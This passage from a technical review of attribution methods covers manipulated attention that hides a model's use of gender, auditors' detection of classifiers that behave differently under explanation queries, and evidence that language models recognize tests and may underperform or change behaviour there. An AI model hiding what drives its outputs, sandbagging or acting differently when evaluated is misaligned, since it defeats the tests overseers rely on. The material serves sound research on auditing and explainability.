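where $\alpha_i$ is the attention on word $i$, $m_i$ is 1 for words the owner wants to hide and 0 for others, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. A BiLSTM normally gave 50.3 percent of its attention to words such as "she" and "Mr." With the penalty, that share fell to 0.08 percent and accuracy stayed at 96.4 percent. A model that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3 percent, so the manipulated one was almost certainly still using them.

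In the BiLSTM, the hidden states of neighbouring words also contained the gender clue. In a similar task, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the gender words to exactly zero after training, and the model still got over 99 percent of cases right. A simpler model, which processes each word separately, could not pass the clue between words. Instead, it learned larger embeddings for the gender words, so that even a tiny attention weight on them had a large effect.

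They then showed the highlighted biographies to three graduate students. The students suspected that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. They rated how well the highlighting captured what drove the predictions at 3.00 out of 4 for ordinary attention and 2.67 for manipulated attention. The sample was small, though the students agreed almost perfectly.

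Pruthi and colleagues also manipulated a small English-to-German translation model, which writes its output word by word. Its attention to the matching English words fell from 20.6 to 7.0 percent, while its score on a standard measure of translation quality fell slightly, from 24.4 to 23.7. Deceptive attention had thus been shown to work on a text-generating model by 2019.

### Detecting the switch

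A classifier that switches between two sets of rules leaves traces. It may refuse a loan to a real applicant and approve an artificial one who is nearly the same. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for such contradictions. For each query, their method finds the most similar real cases and computes

$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

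where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to similar cases that got the same decision and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to those that got a different one. If these distances are 3 and 1, the score is 0.25, and the answer looks suspicious. An auditor then checks whether low scores are more common for artificial queries than for real cases. The auditor can also discard the suspicious queries and draw new ones, which in their experiments brought race back to the top of the explanations.

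On the same three datasets that Slack and colleagues used, this method detected every attack without a false alarm if the auditor set the alarm threshold correctly. For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, because an honest classifier scored 0.11 on one dataset and a dishonest one scored 0.12 on another. An auditor who doesn't yet know which classifiers are honest could hardly choose a threshold that precisely. The auditor also needs a collection of real cases, and the experiments used the 2020 attack rather than one designed to evade this defence.

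Chauhan and colleagues propose multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They report that the product withstood more accurate detectors than either method did alone, but acknowledge that they did not build a detector to target the combination. Another weakness is that multiplying eliminates any feature that either method scores at zero.

Other defences make the artificial cases more realistic, so that a detector has more difficulty telling them from real ones. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes several that draw the cases from the neighbourhood of real data or generate them with a model of the data.

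In all these attacks, a person designed the deception against a known explanation method. Only the attack by Slack and colleagues depends on telling a test from normal use, so it is the closest precedent for a language model that recognizes a test. The retrained networks and the manipulated attention models give misleading explanations for ordinary inputs, and the altered photographs require no change to the model.

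### Recognizing a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". It matters because developers rely on tests to predict how a model will behave after release. But a model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it, and can behave differently without giving a misleading explanation. Recognition, changed behavior and misleading explanations each need their own evidence, and the evidence for recognition is by far the best.

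Some of the evidence that models recognize tests comes from what they write. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify alignment tests from transcripts, often including their precise purpose. Claude 3 Opus had remarked unprompted, during an information retrieval task, that it might be in a test. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in an experimental training run. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

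Developers now also cover the subject in the system cards they publish with new models. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports a relative increase of about 30 percent in comments about being tested from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model words them. A separate analysis of Mythos Preview's internal activations found signs that the model was considering that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite.

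Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic observed more spoken awareness in that later model than in Mythos Preview. Data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. These percentages and the one from the 2025 training run measure different things, so they do not form a trend.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied the same measurements to six openly available models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They began with 16 pairs of prompts that differed in phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". For each layer they averaged the difference in the model's activations:

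$$v=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a(x_i^{\text{user}})-a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations at the last token of prompt $x$. The result, $v$, is a direction inside the model that should separate real use from testing. They checked this by measuring how far along $v$ the activations lay for messages from real users and for prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. In each model's best layer, a randomly chosen user message lay further towards the "user" side than a randomly chosen test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

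This shows that the information is available inside the models, but not that a model concludes it is being tested. User messages and MASK prompts also differ in style. In one model, the separation at the last token peaked at about 80 percent in the earliest layers and then fell to roughly chance, which would fit a difference in wording better than a conclusion about the situation. Random directions separated the prompts less well, but the direction that separated them better could still reflect style.

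The models rarely mentioned testing in their answers. Each produced 3,000 answers to MASK prompts, and another language model graded these for signs of awareness of being tested. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed none, and nearly all the rest showed only weak or ambiguous signs. The rank correlation between these grades and the internal measurements never exceeded 0.19 at any layer, and for four of the six models the highest correlation was below that of a random direction. A low rate of comments about testing is therefore weak evidence that a model has not recognized a test.

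Searching a model's reasoning for such comments may also become less informative. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

As in the 2020 attack, a test can look different from normal use, but now nobody has to build a detector. For that attack, Slack and colleagues labelled artificial cases, trained a classifier to spot them and wrote the rule that switched between two models. Heidari and colleagues found the distinction between tests and normal use already present in the base versions of two Olmo models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Later training made it clearer. A language model presumably encounters exam questions, benchmarks and ordinary conversations in its training text, so it could learn the difference without anyone intending it.

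### Behaving differently because of it

Slack and colleagues' classifier changed its behaviour because its makers designed it to. For a language model, researchers would have to show that recognizing the test caused the change. An honest answer in a test and a dishonest one in ordinary use wouldn't show this, because the two prompts usually differ in other ways.

One approach is to change the model's internal recognition of a test while keeping the prompt the same. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment of this kind by Abdelnabi and Salem. According to their paper's title, controlling test awareness "reveals differential compliance in reasoning models". This is the most direct evidence here that recognition can affect behaviour, though changing activations does not show how often the effect occurs naturally.

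Heidari and colleagues also intervened, by pushing a model's activations towards the "evaluator" side. This raised the score for signs of awareness in its answers by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. But their grader looked for awareness in the text, not for a change in honesty or compliance. The direction came from prompts about evaluators, so pushing the model along it may just have made it write about evaluators. Strong pushes also damaged the output, and at some settings one model returned empty answers.

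The top grade on that scale was for strategic adaptation, which comes closer to a change in behaviour. None of the six finished models received it for more than 0.2 percent of its answers, or six out of 3,000. Even those few cases are doubtful, because the base version of Olmo3-32B received the top grade twelve times and the finished version four times. If the grade reflected a strategy learned in later training, the finished version would probably have received it more often than the base version.

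Frontier models may differ from these smaller ones. Heidari and colleagues describe a case, reported by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable. That decision was reasonable, but it shows only that the evaluator could not rule out a change in behaviour.

Anthropic has also searched for models that deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from several versions of the model and had a language model grade them for underperformance or refusals. The company thought a model might not always write down a plan to underperform, but was unlikely to underperform repeatedly without ever mentioning it. Mowshowitz doubts that this will remain true of more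 capable models. The weak link that Heidari and colleagues found between internal signals and written comments somewhat supports his doubt, although they measured awareness in general, not deliberate underperformance.

### Shaping an explanation because of it

None of these studies examines whether a language model changes its explanation because it recognizes that it is being tested. Unfaithful explanations alone would not show this, since a model's written reasoning can also misdescribe its decisions in ordinary use.

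A direct test would need a case where researchers know what influenced the answer. They could add a hint to a question, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and ask the model to explain that answer. They would then change only the model's internal signal that it is being tested. If the explanations cited the hint more or less often while the hint's effect on the answer stayed the same, recognizing the test would have changed the explanations. If the hint's effect also changed, the explanations might accurately describe a different decision.

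Attribution scores raise a different problem, because the model doesn't write them. If a model processes test prompts differently from ordinary ones, a gradient computed during a test can be accurate for that test but wrong about ordinary use. LIME and SHAP would be more exposed to this problem, since they query the model with prompts that have many words removed. A language model might respond unusually to those prompts, whether it identifies them as a test or just as damaged text. The scores would then describe how the model handles damaged prompts, much as LIME's scores described the harmless classifier in 2020, except that nobody would have planned the mismatch.

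## What model and input size add

Scale can make explanations harder to produce in three ways, but the added difficulty doesn't necessarily make them less faithful. First, LIME and SHAP run a model on many altered copies of a prompt, and a longer prompt can be altered in more ways. Second, a model with more parameters needs more computation for each run. Third, companies keep many of the strongest models on their own servers, where outsiders can send text but can't compute gradients and sometimes can't see probabilities.

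### Sampling instead of counting

Computing exact Shapley values for 20 features takes $2^{20}$ runs of the model, about a million, or 29 hours at ten runs a second. For 1,000 tokens it takes $2^{1000}$ runs, about $10^{301}$, which is too many for any computer. People therefore group features or estimate the values by sampling, as they already did for images.

A simple way to sample is to add the features one at a time in $m$ random orders instead of in every possible order. Suppose that any one of $n$ words is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. Every word then deserves a score of $1/n$, but in each order the first word gets all the credit. With 10 words, 100 random orders credit each word about ten times, so the estimates lie near 0.1. With 1,000 words, 100 orders can credit at most 100 of them. At least 900 words score zero, although they matter exactly as much as the others, and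 this poor result takes up to 100,000 runs of the model. In this example, the typical error relative to the correct score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{m}}$$

The problem is caused by the number of words that share the credit, not by the length of the input itself. If only three of the 1,000 words had this effect, each would come first among the three in about a third of the orders, so 100 orders would easily be enough to find them.

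### Removing sentences from a long context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, rely on the hope that only a few parts of a long text matter. Their user gives a language model a context, such as a Wikipedia article, and wants to know which sentences led it to a particular statement. These needn't be sentences that support the statement, since the model may have misread them. The method has three steps:

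1. Split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and make $n$ shortened copies, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
2. For each copy, compute the probability $p$ that the model gives to the original statement, and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Fit a linear model to the results by minimizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-b-w\cdot v_i\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

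Here $y_i$ is the converted probability for copy $i$, $v_i$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which sources it kept, $b$ is a constant and $w_j$ is the score of source $j$. The second term is the LASSO penalty, which pushes most scores to zero. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the method used 32 copies. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 scores from 32 results, but LASSO can estimate them closely if few differ from zero, and in this example two sentences accounted for most of the effect on the probability.

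To check that such cases are common, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and counted how many removals changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. The number was usually small, even in long contexts. This count misses facts that occur twice, because removing one mention leaves the other in place. The method itself is less likely to miss them, since about a quarter of its random copies lack both mentions.

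Using 32 copies of each context with random sentences removed, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and one-at-a-time removal on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The contexts had up to 872 sentences, though all fitted into 8,192 tokens. One test measured how well the scores predict the effect of removing random sentences, which favours ContextCite because it is fitted to random removals. This test also provides little evidence about the intact text. When a context has 98 sentences, about 95 percent of the random copies keep between 40 and 60 percent of them, and in longer contexts the share clusters even more tightly around half. The other test is more informative because it removes only the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences from the full context, and ContextCite did well on it too.

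The best evidence comes from cases with a known cause. The researchers hid an instruction in the context that changed the model's response, then checked whether ContextCite gave that instruction the highest score. It did for 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and on Phi-3-mini for 90 percent of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 percent of 22 computer-generated ones. The paper's main text gives a figure of over 95 percent for both types of attack, which fits only the Llama result. At least one miss wasn't really an error, because the model refused to summarize an article even without the hidden instruction, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation. However, a planted instruction is easy to identify because a single sentence causes the whole change.

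### Words or sentences

Scoring sentences reduces the number of features, but it doesn't show which word in a sentence mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also scored single words on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset that requires counting or arithmetic. For an answer that mentioned a 26-yard field goal, the highest-scoring word was "26". But the word scores predicted the effects of random removals less well than sentence scores did. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words, or that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. The word and sentence scores also came from different datasets, which may explain part of the gap.

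The choice of unit can decide whether a passage seems to matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) discusses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a classifier gives it a score of +1, which drops to −1 if only "never" or only "fails" is deleted, but stays at +1 if both are deleted because the rest still sounds positive. Deleting either word alone lowers the score by 2, so each word looks strongly positive. But if "never fails" is a single unit, deleting it changes nothing, so it scores zero. Both results are correct, but neither shows that the two words work as a pair.

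### Finding interactions

A linear fit to the four versions of that sentence gives both words a score of 0 and predicts nothing. But one product term describes the classifier perfectly. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent, the score is $(-1)^{m_1+m_2}$. Any function of on-off features is a sum of such terms:

$$f(m)=\sum_{S}F(S)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i\in S}m_i}$$

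where $S$ runs over all sets of features and $F(S)$ is the size of the term for that set. There are $2^n$ terms, so SPEX, which stands for Spectral Explainer, assumes that only a few are large and tries to find them without checking each one.

SPEX chooses its masks so that the terms fall into 256 groups, and it can calculate only the total of each group from the model's outputs. If few terms are large, most groups contain at most one large term. SPEX then repeats the masks with certain features switched between present and absent. This flips the sign of any term that contains an odd number of the switched features, so the pattern of signs identifies the features in the term. SPEX corrects errors that noise causes in this pattern with an error-correcting code of the kind used in telecommunications. It repeats the procedure with three different groupings, subtracting each term it finds so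 that it can identify others.

The number of runs SPEX uses grows slowly, from 16,128 for about ten features to 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992 features. This is wasteful for short inputs. Fourteen features have only 16,384 subsets, so testing every subset would take fewer runs than the 21,504 SPEX uses.

Kang and colleagues measured how well each explanation predicts the model's output when about half of the features, chosen at random, are masked. Their measure, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. They used DistilBERT, a small classifier, for the film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B, which writes its answers, for the other two datasets, DROP and the question-answering set HotpotQA.

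| Features | Reviews, words: SPEX | LIME | DROP, words: SPEX | LIME | HotpotQA, sentences: SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | – | – | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.43 | – | – |
| 512–1,023 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | – | – |

On film reviews, both methods became less accurate as the text grew longer. The model runs far outnumbered the words, so sampling error probably explains little of LIME's decline. More likely, longer reviews contain more interactions between words that a linear model can't represent. Generation didn't cause the decline, because the model was a classifier. On the two tasks where the model writes an answer, LIME became more accurate as the input grew longer.

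SHAP's results were far worse, falling to −17.31 on reviews of over 1,000 words. This doesn't show that sampling made the Shapley values inaccurate, because even exact values can score badly on this test. In the ten-word example above, they predict an output of 0.5 when half the words are missing, while the true output is still 1. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, Shapley values divide up the output for the full text and aren't meant to predict the output when words are missing.

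LIME's scores on Llama conflict less than they seem to with the later paper on AT2, in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues defend linear models because they often predict the effects of removals well. They judge those predictions by rank correlation, and for a well-fitted linear model a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.5.

SPEX's predictions are better, but one explanation takes tens of thousands of runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce that number by about a factor of ten. They noticed that when a large set of features interacts, its subsets usually do too. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains a series of them to predict the model's output from random masks, then extracts the interactions from the trees. The experiments used about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for an input of 100 features. Butler and colleagues measured the nesting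 of interactions on DistilBERT and on CLIP, which matches images with captions. Neither model generates text, but the method also predicted the outputs of 8-billion-parameter Llama models better than a linear fit did, which suggests that the pattern holds there too.

HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the labels are a plain list of sentences, while SPEX returns combinations. Matching human labels is also evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model.

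### Models that return only text

SPEX doesn't need gradients, but it does need a number to explain. Kang and colleagues could use it on GPT-4o mini, a hosted model, because OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for "True" and "False". Some interfaces return only text, but the user can still get a number by generating a new answer for each damaged prompt and measuring how much it differs from the original. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the words of one answer would have to move, in a space where similar words lie close together, to become the words of the other. It then fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does. This works with any chatbot, but every damaged prompt requires a whole new answer, and two answers can differ in wording for no important reason.

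Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, move the work to a training phase. They collect responses from the hosted model and train a small network to give real pairs of prompt and response a low number, called the energy, and mismatched pairs a higher one. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences behind a given response sentence $y$. If $x_S$ are the selected sentences and $x_R$ the rest, training minimizes

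$$E(x_S,y)-E(x_R,y)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $E$ is the energy and the last term penalizes selecting many sentences. Training takes 20,000 queries to the hosted model. After that, explanations need none, whereas the text-only version of LIME needs up to 1,000 for each prompt. The new method, called ESCI in the paper's tables, is therefore cheaper after 20 long prompts.

To test it, the researchers gave models a list of facts and asked for a short biography. They compared how well the model could still produce a given sentence of the biography when it saw only the selected facts and when it saw only the others. The table shows this difference for Llama-3.1-8B, and higher values are better.

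| How they judged survival | ESCI | LIME, text only | String matching | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.060 | −0.244 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.023 | 0.301 | 0.240 | −0.107 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.124 | 0.421 | 0.725 | −0.180 |

Entailment measures whether the new text implies the old sentence, and Rezaee and colleagues consider it the most reliable of the three measures. LIME did better than ESCI on all three. String matching, which looks for shared words without querying the model, did best on log-likelihood, so that measure seems to reward copying. ESCI saves queries but loses accuracy. It also learns which sentences usually go together, not what caused a particular answer, so it may credit a fact that such answers normally use even when the model didn't use it. Rezaee and colleagues describe their attributions as observational and note that the networks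 have to be trained for each task.

The results also include a rare direct comparison of LIME with and without access to the model's probabilities. LIME scored 0.149 on entailment with the probabilities and 0.131 with only the text. Hiding the probabilities therefore did little harm to LIME's score on this task, but it made each run slower because the model had to write a new text.

### Larger models

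The computation for one run of an ordinary Transformer is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so 32 runs of a 70-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as 280 runs of an 8-billion-parameter one. Some researchers reduce the computation by explaining a smaller model instead. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses a smaller model to approximate the effect of removing each source from a larger one's context, and finds that changing the smaller model's size trades faithfulness for speed. An explanation of a small model is therefore an imperfect substitute for one of a large model, though this doesn't show that the large model is harder to explain.

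Cohen-Wang and colleagues come closest to testing that. They repeated their ContextCite experiments on Llama-3-70B, using 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, and ContextCite with 32 copies still scored better than the competing methods. Attribution evidently doesn't collapse between 8 and 70 billion parameters. But the experiments compared methods on the same model rather than comparing the two models, and each model wrote its own responses, so a small decline in faithfulness could have gone unnoticed.

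A proper test of model size would have several sizes of one model family score the same fixed response to the same prompts, with the same sentences removed and the same number of runs. If the explanations predicted the effects of removal less well for the larger models, size would be the likely cause. None of the studies described here did this, so the effect of model size on the faithfulness of attribution is still untested. The evidence on input length is mixed, since faithfulness declined with longer inputs on a classifier but did not decline consistently on generated answers. The only certain effect of larger models and longer inputs is that attribution takes more computation.

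## What generating text step by step adds

When a language model answers a prompt $x$ with a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens, the log-probability of the reply is a sum with one term for each token:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the reply tokens before $y_t$. Every reply token except the last has two roles here, as the output in its own term and as an input in all later terms. Besides choosing between a single token and the whole reply, anyone who wants an explanation therefore has to decide whether words that the model wrote itself can receive credit.

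### Three explanations of one translation

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* illustrates this with a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". The table shows three ways to explain the translation, treating each French word as one token.

| Setting | Output | Score | Can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | "noir" | $\log p(\text{noir}\mid x,\text{Le chien est})$ | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
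| Prompt only | "noir" | The same | The prompt |
| Whole span | "Le chien est noir" | The sum of all four log-probabilities | The prompt |

In the next-token setting, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. In the prompt-only setting, most of the credit goes to "black". In the whole-span setting, "dog" should also gain credit, since it accounts for "chien".

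The paper calls such a setting an attribution contract and defines it by five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- The *score* is the number to explain, such as a token's probability or its logit (the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities).
- The *conditioning* is whatever the analyst holds fixed.
- The *output* is the token, passage or intermediate state in question.
- The *process* is the way the model generates, for example from left to right.
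- The *eligible features* are the parts of the input that can receive credit.

A fixed token keeps its actual value in the input, but Integrated Gradients doesn't fade it in from the baseline. This can also change the scores of the other tokens. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for two prompt tokens and $g$ for a token the model wrote, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1 for each, and suppose the score is

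$$f=x_1g+0.7\,x_2$$

If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $g$ fade in together, $x_1$ and $g$ split the credit for their product, so $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0.7. If $g$ stays fixed at 1, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ still gets 0.7, which reverses the ranking of the two prompt tokens. A next-token map with the reply's scores hidden is therefore not the same as a prompt-only map.

The prompt-only setting leaves out influence that passes through the reply, as in the Krusty Krab example. The English word "dog" led to "chien", a masculine noun that requires "noir" rather than "noire". But with "chien" held fixed, "dog" gets little credit for "noir".

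Classifiers also pass information through intermediate stages, their hidden layers, but a gradient can follow those by the chain rule. It can't follow the step at which the software picks one token, because that choice is discrete. The full effect of the prompt on a late token involves every reply the model might have begun:

$$p(y_t\mid x)=\sum_{y_{<t}}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,p(y_{<t}\mid x)$$

The number of possible beginnings grows exponentially with their length, so in practice one would have to sample many replies for every altered prompt. The whole-span setting avoids this because it covers only the exact reply the model gave. But someone who wants to know why a long answer ended in a particular number gets an explanation of the entire answer instead.

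### Credit for the model's own words

The *self-attribution fallacy* is the mistake of reading a next-token map as if it showed how the prompt affected the output. Suppose a model summarizes a document and invents a fact. A next-token map may attribute the invented fact mostly to the preceding words of the summary and only slightly to the document. A user might conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error and try to fix the way the model generates text. A prompt-only map might instead highlight a misleading passage in the document.

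In the paper, Giang Nguyen measured how much credit the model's own earlier words receive. The main model, the open language model OLMoE-1B-7B, answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions Open dataset in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients with a zero-embedding baseline to the logit of each answer token. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the attribution (ignoring signs), the question 25 percent and the system prompt 10 percent. The remaining 36 percent went to the markers that structure a chat, much of it to the attention sink at the start of the text.

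Nguyen then held the earlier answer tokens fixed, so that only the prompt could receive credit. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two top-five lists shared 56 percent of their tokens on average. The 29 percent figure probably depends on answer length, because in a long reply the model's own words soon outnumber those in the question.

The choice of score changed the rankings about as much. For the same answer token, the rank correlation was 0.62 between logit and probability, 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.47 between probability and log-probability. The last figure may seem odd, since the two scores always rise and fall together. Their gradients at any one point even rank the tokens identically, because

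$$\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$$

But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and the probability version gives more weight to points where the answer token is already likely. Image classifiers also have logits and probabilities, so this ambiguity did not originate with generated text.

### Experts that switch along the path

Part of the reordering may be numerical error, because Integrated Gradients works poorly on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the prompt, the router can switch experts and make the output jump. If the output rises steadily by 1 along the path and jumps by another 1 at a switch, the gradient captures only the steady rise, so the scores miss half of the total change.

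Nguyen measured the missing part, called the completeness residual, as

$$\frac{\sum_t\big|\sum_i A_i^{(t)}-\big(f_t(x)-f_t(x')\big)\big|}{\sum_t\big|f_t(x)-f_t(x')\big|}$$

where $A_i^{(t)}$ is the attribution of input token $i$ for answer token $t$, $f_t$ is the logit of that answer token, and $x'$ is the baseline. On 60 questions, the median residual was 56 percent with 20 steps along the path, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200. More steps normally reduce the error, but here they didn't do so reliably.

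When Nguyen kept the router fixed on the experts it had chosen for the real prompt, the median error fell to 37 percent with 50 steps and 17 percent with 200. The error was lower than with free routing for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200. Switching between experts is therefore a main source of the error. But an explanation computed with fixed routing describes a slightly different model, one that uses the real prompt's experts even when the input is the baseline.

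Steerling-8B, the masked-diffusion model, does not switch between experts. Its residual generally fell as the number of steps grew, though one version still had a residual of 13 percent after 2,048 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues had considered 20 to 300 steps enough. The problem with experts comes from the architecture, not from generation, since a classifier built from experts would make the same jumps.

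Rankings with a large residual could still be useful. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their attribution, the ranking did better than random orders for 91 percent of the answer tokens. Adding tokens back instead gave 78 percent. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). Completeness is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking is useful, although beating a random order is a weak test. Nguyen also notes that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to incomplete methods, but that doesn't make them reliable.

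All these results come from one attribution method applied to short answers, mainly from two models. The models differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in how they generate text. Nguyen works at Guide Labs, as do Madsen and colleagues, and may share their interest in showing that ordinary models are hard to explain. The paper's central point, that a next-token score and a prompt-only score measure different things, follows from the factorization and hardly depends on the experiments.

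### Tracing influence through the reply

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) try to recover the influence that passes through the reply. Their framework, CAGE, applies an existing attribution method to each sentence of the reply and lets earlier reply sentences receive credit. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that the scores for each reply sentence add up to 1. This gives a graph with arrows from earlier sentences to later ones.

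Take a prompt that says "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens" and "She gives away 5 pens". The model writes "Ann starts with 12 pens" and then "She has 7 left". Suppose the sentence about 12 pens depends entirely on the boxes, and the final answer depends 60 percent on the 12 pens and 40 percent on the gift. The usual approach drops the reply's own share, so only the gift gets credit. CAGE passes the 60 percent back to the boxes. If $A$ is the table of arrow weights, the total influence is

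$$A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A^2$ covers routes through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ routes through two, and so on. The series ends because no arrow points backwards.

Because the rescaling makes the prompt's scores for each reply sentence add up to 1, it can overstate the prompt's influence. If the model wrote a sentence from memorized facts and the prompt hardly mattered, CAGE would still divide the full credit among the prompt's sentences. CAGE also assumes that influence carries over from one sentence to the next. A reply sentence may take the name "Ann" and the number 12 from different parts of the prompt. If a later calculation uses only the number, CAGE still passes credit back to both parts. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction and don't claim that it shows the model's internal computation.

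CAGE was tested with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test on arithmetic problems added filler sentences that read "Unrelated sentence." and measured coverage, the fraction of relevant prompt sentences whose credit lies between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average. In one of the larger gains, coverage rose from 0.191 to 0.442, so more than half of the relevant sentences still got too much or too little credit. The measure also penalizes a correct explanation if the model relies on one sentence much more than on the others.

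The paper's abstract presents the 40 percent as a gain in faithfulness, but the separate faithfulness tests showed smaller average gains of 11 percent on two datasets and 16 percent on the arithmetic problems. These tests delete prompt sentences in order of their scores and record how the probability of the original output falls. CAGE did better in all 80 of these comparisons, so the improvement is at least consistent.

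Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also argue that methods from the classifier era fail on autoregressive models, but they explain one next token at a time. Their score for token $i$ is

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i)$$

where $M_i$ measures how much attention flows from token $i$ to the predicted position, taking the size of the value vectors into account. $S_i$ is the curvature of the log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, $I_i$ is the change in the next-token probabilities when token $i$ is masked, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

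The curvature is supposed to catch tokens that matter even though their gradient is close to zero. One of the paper's examples is the function $\log(1+e^z)$ at very negative values of $z$, but the curvature is also close to zero there. At $z=-5$, the slope is about 0.0067 and the curvature is slightly smaller. In such flat regions, only the masking term can show that the token matters.

HETA scored highest in the paper's main comparisons, but one of the paper's measures can't be right as described. Pramanik and colleagues joined a story passage to a science passage that answers a question, then subtracted the share of attribution on the story from the share on the science passage. Since the shares add up to 1, the difference can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and more than 2 for four other methods. The test also covers only the first token of the answer, before the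 model has any output of its own to read, so it doesn't measure how the methods handle the problem that generation adds. The flat gradients and unreliable attention weights that motivate HETA were already known from classifiers.

### Explaining a sequence of denoising steps

A masked-diffusion language model starts with a reply made of mask tokens and replaces them with words over a series of denoising steps, rather than writing from left to right. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* separates three questions about such a model when it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris": what led to a particular half-finished reply, which stage committed the model to "Paris", and which prompt words led to "Paris". Measuring how much a stage matters requires disturbing that stage, letting the process run to the end and seeing how much the log-probability of the reply changes.

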